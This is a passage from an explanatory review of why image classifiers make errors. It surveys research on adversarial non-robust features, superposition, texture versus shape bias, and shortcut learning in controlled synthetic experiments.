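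On ImageNet, the choice of pixels made much less difference. A new Inception v3 scored 64.5% on a random tenth of each picture's pixels, about 7 points less than on a selected tenth. A tenth is nearly 9,000 pixels, as many as in a square thumbnail 95 pixels wide. People might recognise quite a lot in it, but the researchers tested people only on CIFAR-10.

### Ensembles and input dropout

Small sufficient sets of pixels seem to be associated with misclassification. On CIFAR-10, the sets for misclassified pictures were smaller than those for correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures and should therefore have needed more pixels to reach the same confidence threshold.

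Carter and colleagues therefore tried to make the sets larger. They first used an ensemble, which averages the logits of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s scored 96.07%, compared with 95.17% for one, and needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. This makes sense if different networks rely on different pixels, because a set then has to work for several of them at once.

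They also tried input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.17% to 94.15% on normal pictures but rose from 75.08% to 80.35% on pictures with noise, blur or other damage. The sufficient sets also grew.

Neither ensembling nor dropout removed the problem. Both produced larger sets, which people generally recognise more easily, but the researchers did not ask anyone to classify these particular sets, so their size is only indirect evidence of progress.

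### Features that a tiny change can reverse

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label, whereas researchers had often treated such errors as flaws in the networks.

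They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, such as all changes below a certain size:

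$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class, but small changes to the image can make it point to the wrong one. Suppose $y f(x)$, the label times the feature's value, averages 0.8 for one feature, and the worst small change lowers it by 0.1. The average is still 0.7, so the feature is robust. If another feature averages 0.5 and a small change can lower it by 0.9, an attacker can bring the average down to −0.4, and the feature then points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because both reduce the loss.

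To check whether real pictures contain non-robust features, the researchers built training sets that look completely mislabelled. They altered a picture of, say, a dog imperceptibly until a standard network labelled it "cat", then stored it with that label. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all pictures of one class received the same wrong label. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, is a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

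| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed rule for new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible animals would label every dog "cat" and score close to zero on the test. The new network scored 43.7% (last row), so it must have learned something from the faint alterations that also holds for normal pictures.

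Ilyas and colleagues also showed that removing some features from the training data can make a network more robust. They trained a network to resist small alterations, then adjusted unrelated pictures until they produced nearly the same values in its penultimate layer as the original training pictures did. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures classified normal pictures accurately and was fairly hard to fool with small alterations.

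Both experiments show that networks can learn from signals people do not see. The experiments do not measure how much such signals contribute to the label a network gives an unaltered photograph, so they cannot establish whether one of these signals helped cause the lynx to be labelled a park bench.

### Objections and replies

The alterations might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, using only ten provably robust features. After training on the set with random labels, the classifier scored 23.5% on normal pictures, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the result for restricted ImageNet, not CIFAR-10.) After training on the set with the fixed rule, it scored 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing.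 Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar result without altering any pictures. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace also used a network that recognises handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. Wallace argues that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a process called distillation.

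Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, but say that distillation can pass on useful features only if the first network has some. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a new network could learn the same association from the error. That seems right, but it also shows that success on mislabelled pictures need not involve anything invisible, since people can see green. The fixed-rule experiment is stronger evidence for patterns people cannot recognise, because its visible features point to the wrong class.

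Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for alterations that fool one network but leave ten similar networks unaffected. Under one common limit on the size of the change, these alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard alterations fooled the target 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1% of the time.

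Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds. The test below counts answers that match the correct label and answers that match the wrong label given by the rule.

| Alterations in the training pictures | Correct label | Label given by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed to fool only one network | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's alterations, the new network learned almost entirely from the visible objects. With standard alterations, it still followed the visible objects more often than the hidden signal. Under a different limit on the size of the change, it followed the hidden signal more often, with 33.2% of its answers correct and 27.3% following the rule. How strongly a network prefers hidden signals to visible objects therefore depends on how researchers make the alterations.

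Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing flaws in the networks will not remove those. They add that Nakkiran's alterations did not fool other networks, and that networks could not learn anything from them. This supports their view that alterations work across networks when the networks share useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates the two kinds, using "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

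One weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature is that it includes features whose fragile part predicts nothing. Goh, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), points out that adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one creates such a feature. The sum still predicts the label, but a tiny change can reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but say that their experiment rules it out. The alterations would reverse only the useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on normal pictures.

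Later work questions how unfamiliar these features are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network could be easy to fool while still relying on the animal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a harder test: whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone. It concludes that these features fall short of natural ones.

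### Interference between features that share neurons

A newer explanation starts from superposition, the sharing of neurons between concepts. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

where $h$ is the list of neuron values and each direction has length one. The sum is interference from other features. Suppose that 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the reading for "cat", but raising all 50 adds 0.5. Few features are active in a normal photograph, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once, and the resulting change may look like noise because the features have nothing else in common.

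*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks when superposition formed, but it was cautious about applying this result to real classifiers. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of such vulnerability. They also reinterpreted the mislabelled training sets, proposing that a new network can learn from them because the alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. They offered no experiment to test this.

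The evidence from a real network is indirect. Sparse autoencoders trained on several versions of ResNet18 rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more easily, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, strong attacks raised the number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived which attacks should work best on a simple artificial network. The attacks they then found by trial closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

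Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 that compressed each image into a few numbers just before the final layer. An attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the network used only two numbers, the overlap between the class weights predicted these side effects with an average correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-number network was also much less accurate (58.7% compared with 89.3%), so the strong result comes from a classifier with unusually little room to represent its classes. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause.

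The results suggest another reason why an attack on one network often fools a second. When strong correlations in the artificial training data forced different networks to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks carried over, compared with only 5% when the data was uncorrelated. On this view, a feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its neurons.

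The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the tests on vision transformers measured overlap between class weights in the final layer, not between features inside the network. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to change how a large classifier packs its features while keeping its training pictures the same. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this in a real network.

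## Texture, shape and colour

People can see textures such as fur, bark and brickwork as well as any network can, but they rarely use them to identify objects. Most would recognise a cat from its silhouette alone. Since 2018, researchers have argued about whether networks instead identify objects mainly by texture. A network that did so might label a wooden bridge "park bench" because of its wood grain, even though nothing in the picture is shaped like a bench.

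### Recognising objects from small patches

A ResNet-50 averages local scores that each depend on a wide area of the photograph, so it can still take the arrangement of parts into account. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, removed most of that ability by replacing many of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. In the resulting network, BagNet, each local score depends on a patch no more than 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the photograph's area. BagNet averages these scores, so it ignores where the patches are.

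With 33-pixel patches, BagNet had the correct label among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches, it still did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

Because the patch scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which patches produced a label. The strongest patches for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up in the training photographs. Both BagNet and VGG-16 mislabelled a photograph of a cleaver. BagNet labelled it "granny smith", and the strongest evidence for that label came from the edges of green cucumber pieces, which look like parts of an apple when seen alone.

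BagNet shows that small patches are enough for high accuracy, but ordinary networks may not work the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers masked parts of a picture separately and together. In BagNet, masking distant parts together changes a logit by the sum of the separate changes. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper networks. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when pictures were scrambled in a way that preserved their local patterns. People found these pictures much harder. The scrambling method does not work for ResNets, so this result applies only to the older VGG design.

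A 33-pixel patch can contain shapes as well as texture, however. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks, for example. These experiments show that a network can do well while ignoring how parts are arranged, but they do not show that it ignores the shapes of the parts.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely more on shape or texture. They used style transfer, which combines the layout of one photograph with the surface patterns of another. One image showed a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

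The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on a category. After leaving out the images whose shape and texture came from the same category, the researchers computed

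$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. People's shape bias was 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%.

To test whether a CNN could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% and put the correct label in its top five for 79.0% of repainted test pictures. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored only 10.0% on the same measure, although the same design reaches 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. Recognising the repainted pictures therefore seems to require larger structures.

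The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to encourage this. Shape alone did not give the best results on ordinary pictures. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 60.18% on them, compared with 76.13% for the standard ResNet-50. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary pictures gave 76.72%.

### How training alters the use of texture

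In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of the texture bias from ordinary training to data augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures so that a network sees many versions of each. The standard method cuts out a region covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline. When the researchers always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

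They then added other changes one after another. Each row in the table includes the changes above it.

| Training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
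| Alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Training on images with ordinary blur, noise and colour changes can produce a network that usually classifies by shape, without repainting the images. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 5.5 points, which suggests that texture is useful evidence there.

The training objective mattered less than the alterations made to the training pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled pictures by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's advantage over ordinary training. Architecture also had a small effect. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention changed its shape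 bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter. ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This is further evidence that CNNs have no basic difficulty with overall shape.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the style-transfer test favours texture in networks and shape in people. When style transfer gives a cat the texture of elephant skin, it also spreads that texture over the background. A network that averages evidence over the whole picture therefore receives more texture evidence than it would if only the cat had elephant skin. In the same way, planks that fill most of a picture can outweigh a small lynx.

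A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues partly supports this objection. When they cut textures to fit object silhouettes and left the background white, the networks' texture bias weakened. However, the researchers considered these images harder to interpret because the images do not cleanly separate shape from texture.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the "texture" in these images includes colour and parts of outlines. For instance, the picture that supplied the bottle texture showed many bottles side by side, so a network that classifies such an image as "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a small bottle.

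Their third objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, and still found a substantial shape bias. But this control used the same icons, so it does not rule out their influence.

### Removing one cue at a time

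Burgert and colleagues removed one cue from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Twenty participants chose from an alphabetical grid of category names instead of icons.

To disrupt global shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but is designed to keep strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

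| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

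The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Disrupting local shape also hurt people most, but they kept 76%. With newer training methods, the same ResNet-50 design kept 62%, almost as much as the ViT, and CLIP was close to people in every column.

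The pattern also held on ordinary ImageNet test pictures from all 1,000 classes, where a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Among the exceptions, "stone wall", "zebra" and "corn" depended unusually little on local shape, and "stingray" depended unusually strongly on texture. These exceptions help explain irrelevant labels, because a repetitive background could easily trigger a label like "stone wall", which a network gave to the garter snake beside some stones.

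Colour mattered least. Classifiers lost almost all their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues left only colour in the pictures. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, by Fel, Béthune and colleagues, still reports that the features a ResNet-50 could extract most easily included detectors for the colours of grass and sky, while detectors for ears, whiskers and insect legs needed more computation. But a feature that is easy to extract may not distinguish many objects.

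How much a classifier relies on each cue also depends on the task. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, except those trained on chest X-rays, which are greyscale. Those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, probably because fields and housing estates have distinctive patterns but no standard outline.

### Weaknesses of the removal test

The 800 photographs were mostly those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still give the right answer. This may partly explain why the standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture on these photographs but only 62% on ordinary ImageNet, although ordinary ImageNet is also a harder test because it has more classes.

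The alterations also differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The comparison is therefore between removing about half of the texture and removing most of the shape. The researchers acknowledge that no alteration removes a cue completely, and they report similar patterns with other methods, such as Gaussian blur.

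Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet. The shuffled pictures scored perfectly on the researchers' texture measures, but the formulas cap each score at 1, so the scores could not reflect any fine detail the new edges added.

The new edges also cut through the patches a network uses. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a single tile at about 44% of positions in a 3 by 3 grid but at only about 2.5% in a 6 by 6 grid, where each tile is about 37 pixels wide. In the 6 by 6 grid, nearly every patch would contain a false edge, which could affect even a BagNet, although it does not use the arrangement of patches. The drop from 83% to 28% is therefore consistent with a network that uses evidence from patches of roughly this size, but it does not show whether that evidence is a contour, a texture or both.

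The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the category's total probability exceeded 50%, so some "errors" were just low confidence. Counting the most probable label instead made little difference. The standard ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36% for disrupted local shape and from 80% to 84% for reduced texture.

The study is convincing evidence that a standard CNN can still recognise most objects when images lose much of their fine texture. It is weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because the study did not degrade the two cues equally.

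### Why preference and reliance can differ

Cue-conflict tests measure which cue determines a classifier's answer when two cues disagree (preference), while removing a cue measures how much accuracy depends on it when the cues agree (reliance). The two results can therefore seem to contradict each other even when both are correct.

In a hypothetical network, a cat's shape adds 3 to the logit for "cat" in an ordinary photograph, its fur adds 2, and the highest logit for any other class is 2.5. This network relies on shape, because removing the shape lowers the "cat" logit to 2 and changes the prediction, while removing the fur leaves it at 3, which is still the highest.

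Whether a network's label matches the shape or the texture can depend on how much of the picture the texture covers. If elephant skin covers only the cat, it might add 2 to the score for "elephant". With "cat" at 3, the network would answer "cat". If the skin covers the background too, it might add 4, and the same network would answer "elephant".

The two measures can differ even when the texture covers only the object. If the fur added 4 instead of 2, either cue alone would exceed 2.5, so removing one of them would not reduce accuracy. But if the shape and texture indicated different classes, the classifier would still choose the texture's class, because the texture adds 4 and the shape adds only 3.

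For an image of a lynx on a bridge, preference is the more relevant measure, because the animal and the planks support different labels. But the usual cue-conflict images exaggerate the area of the texture, so researchers also have to control the texture's size and noise to learn which cue a classifier prefers when neither has an advantage.

### New measures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape-bias formula does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that matches the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

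Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. In one study, CNNs that could choose any ImageNet class matched the shape of cue-conflict images 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. With a restricted list of classes, they matched the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30% of the time. Calculated from these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

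The researchers therefore made separate images for shape and texture, with 6,000 source pictures in 20 categories. They took shapes from objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and textures from things such as strawberries and brain coral. For each cue they compute

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the correct label's position in the network's full ranking for image $i$. If the correct label comes first, second and tenth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53.

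On these images, texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new figure depends heavily on the choice of categories, because different objects supply the shapes and the textures, and easier textures or harder shapes would change the balance. The result shows that a ResNet-50 can recognise both kinds of cue, but since no image contains both, it doesn't show which one the network would follow in a photograph that does.

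Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately is more informative than measuring the preference between them. Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the numerical precision of ResNets, which damages the networks. On cue-conflict images, the shape preference rose, as if the networks were becoming more like people. On the new images, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell. Across 32 ResNet-50s with different training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

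They also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully removing fine texture and for relying on ratios. The first criticism is fair, since the filter left half of the fine texture in place. The second is less convincing, because all the networks in that study scored between 86% and 96% on the original photographs, so dividing by that score changed the results little.

Sensitivity and shape bias don't measure whether a network recognises how an object's parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested this ability in 86 networks, using generated images in which the overall arrangement matters. Neither a network's ImageNet accuracy nor its shape bias fully explained its score. A network can therefore prefer shape to texture by recognising parts such as ears and paws, without recognising that they are arranged as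 a cat.

Researchers still use the older formula. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) modelled its training images on the development of human vision and measured success partly by shape bias on cue-conflict images.

### Models that answer in words

Users can tell a multimodal language model what to look for in a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested a range of these models on cue-conflict images. When the models chose labels from a list, their shape bias was between 52.9% and 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

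Most of this preference for shape probably comes from the image encoder. The CLIP encoder in many of these models had a shape bias of about 60% by itself. In 11 comparisons between a complete model and its encoder, the language model significantly raised shape bias in two and lowered it in two.

Gavrikov and colleagues also moved one model's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two cues. The encoder must therefore have passed on information about both cues, and the wording influenced which one determined the answer. Steering towards texture was often easier than towards shape. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

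### Whether networks converge on human concepts

Texture bias has become part of a wider argument on AI alignment forums about whether machines learn the same concepts as people. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which it attributes to John Wentworth. The hypothesis is that the world contains useful summaries, such as "tree", which many different kinds of mind should come to use. A classifier that identifies cats by their fur seems to be a counterexample, because it gives the same labels as people but for different reasons. Defenders can reply that people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes, while ImageNet networks are trained only on still pictures.

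The forum post *convergent abstraction hypothesis* makes the weaker claim that two learners may form similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, but that the similarity may disappear if either changes. In the same way, sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different.

The post's main example is an image classifier that examines each picture at several resolutions. To make it label an elephant "dinosaur", an attack had to colour the elephant green and add spikes, because faint noise was not enough. The green colour and spikes also make sense to a person.

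The experiments on texture favour the weaker claim. ResNet-50's use of shape changed greatly when it was trained on different pictures, although its architecture stayed the same, so the world alone does not determine the concepts it learns. CLIP scored close to people in Burgert and colleagues' test, but that is only limited evidence of shared concepts, because two observers can be equally accurate while failing on different pictures.

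The post discusses this distinction because an AI system's concept of "good" might similarly match people's in ordinary cases but diverge under strong optimisation.

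## Experiments on which of several predictive features a network uses

Photographs make it hard to find out why a network uses one cue and not another. Fur, ears and a sofa may all predict "cat", but nobody knows exactly how well each one predicts it. Some researchers therefore make artificial images, in which they control how well each feature predicts the label. They train a network on images with two features that both predict the label, then test it on images where those features point to different labels. For example, if the network learned from red triangles in class 1 and blue squares in class 2, its label for a red square shows whether it used colour or shape.

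An early study, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), found that a network relied more on a low-level cue than a high-level one when both were equally present. When the low-level cue became unreliable, the network used the high-level cue as well. The high-level cue, a set of symbols, took by far the most passes through the training data to learn. The study suggests that training settles on the first good solution it reaches.

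### Easy features and hard ones

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which two of these features, such as shape and colour, always went together, so either one was enough to predict the label. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from the network's internal activations.

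Colour was the easiest feature to read from the activations, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less readable feature even harder to read than it had been at the start, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. The order of shape and texture is the reverse of the usual result for networks trained on ImageNet, which suggests that it depends on the images.

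These tests measure what a network represents, which can differ from what it uses. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports surprising mismatches between the two. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen directly tested which feature a network uses, but with lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. A weighted sum of the first 16 numbers was enough to extract the easy feature. Extracting the hard feature from the other 16 required an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Knowing only one of the two doesn't help predict the answer, so no weighted sum can extract the hard feature.

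A small fully connected network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one, even when the easy feature matched the label in only 80% of examples and the hard feature matched it in 90%. However, the network had only 256 training examples and might have learned the hard feature better with more. The NeurIPS meta-review of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) lists two remaining concerns: the results might not transfer to data such as ImageNet, and the paper did not control the difficulty of the features.

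### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, took up both concerns. They gave each example a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for a shortcut feature and $z_c$ for a core feature. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign matches the label:

$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

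Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature. They varied it mainly by amplification, which multiplies a feature by a factor $\alpha$ before adding it to the input:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The input $x$ is a list of 100 numbers, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random vectors of length one. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut feature larger in the input but doesn't change its predictivity, because the sign of $z_s$ still matches the label just as often. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also varied nesting, which first passes a feature through layers of a random network, so the trained network has to undo those layers to recover it.

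Some use of a shortcut feature can be statistically correct, so the experiments compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They scored reliance from −1 (core feature only) to 1 (shortcut feature only). Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's. For example, suppose that when the features disagree, a network follows the shortcut 70% of the time and the best classifier follows it 30% of the time. If both give the expected answer whenever the features agree, their scores are 0.4 and −0.4, and the shortcut bias is 0.8.

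When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut feature even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were biased toward the shortcut when its predictivity was 0.85, the core feature's was 0.9, and the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Given how strongly the two features were correlated, the best classifier would have weighted the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut.

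The bias grew as the researchers added layers. Networks that only computed weighted sums had almost none, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, was enough to produce it. Networks also relied more on a lightly nested feature than on a deeply nested one.

The same thing happened when a ResNet-18 had to predict labels from simple images of a circle and a square, whose colours gave the values of the two features. When both were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. With four times the square's area, the circle had too much influence even when it was less predictive. Scenery usually covers more of a photograph than the animal in front of it, so a network might rely on scenery too much even if the animal predicts the label better.

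### Signal and noise

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) had already linked feature preference to size. Wolff and Wolff used ten features on a black background: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of features, such as a plus sign with a banded texture. They trained a ResNet-18 on five such classes, then showed it new pairs that combined features from different classes and counted how often each feature determined the network's answer.

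Networks most often relied on the features that covered the most pixels, whether those were shapes, textures or colours. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. With size held constant, networks relied less on a feature if its colour varied more from image to image, if it looked more like a feature of another class, or if it was missing from some of its own class's images. Wolff and Wolff call pixel count the signal and the other three factors noise. Once these factors were equal across features, they found no strong preference among colour, shape and texture.

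They also returned to the cue-conflict images on which ResNet-50 had seemed to prefer texture. Making the background white, so that only the object was textured, raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. Halving the size of the masked object raised it to 87.7%, because a textured area shrinks faster than its outline. At that size, though, the network predicted either the shape or the texture category for only 57.1% of images, compared with 65.8% originally.

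Pixel count alone cannot explain every preference. Wolff and Wolff repeated an earlier experiment in which each training image of a handwritten digit had one extra pixel whose position indicated the digit's class. Networks trained on these images scored close to chance on ordinary digits, so they had relied on the pixel even though the digit was much larger. Wolff and Wolff attribute this to noise, since people write a 7 in many ways but the pixel for a 7 is always in the same place. When they kept only training digits that were close to the average for their class, the network learned to use the digits and ignored the pixel.

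They summarise their results as "signal minus noise", but give no common unit for pixels, variation and overlap. The formula therefore explains only after the fact why the network uses the single pixel. It could not have predicted how much the digits must vary before the network uses the pixel instead.

Other experiments do find a consistent preference for one feature. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on simple drawn objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label. All three networks relied mostly on colour. Without colour as a cue, they relied mostly on size. This need not contradict Wolff and Wolff, because colour may have had the stronger signal. Every pixel of a coloured object shows its colour, while only the pixels along its edge show its shape.

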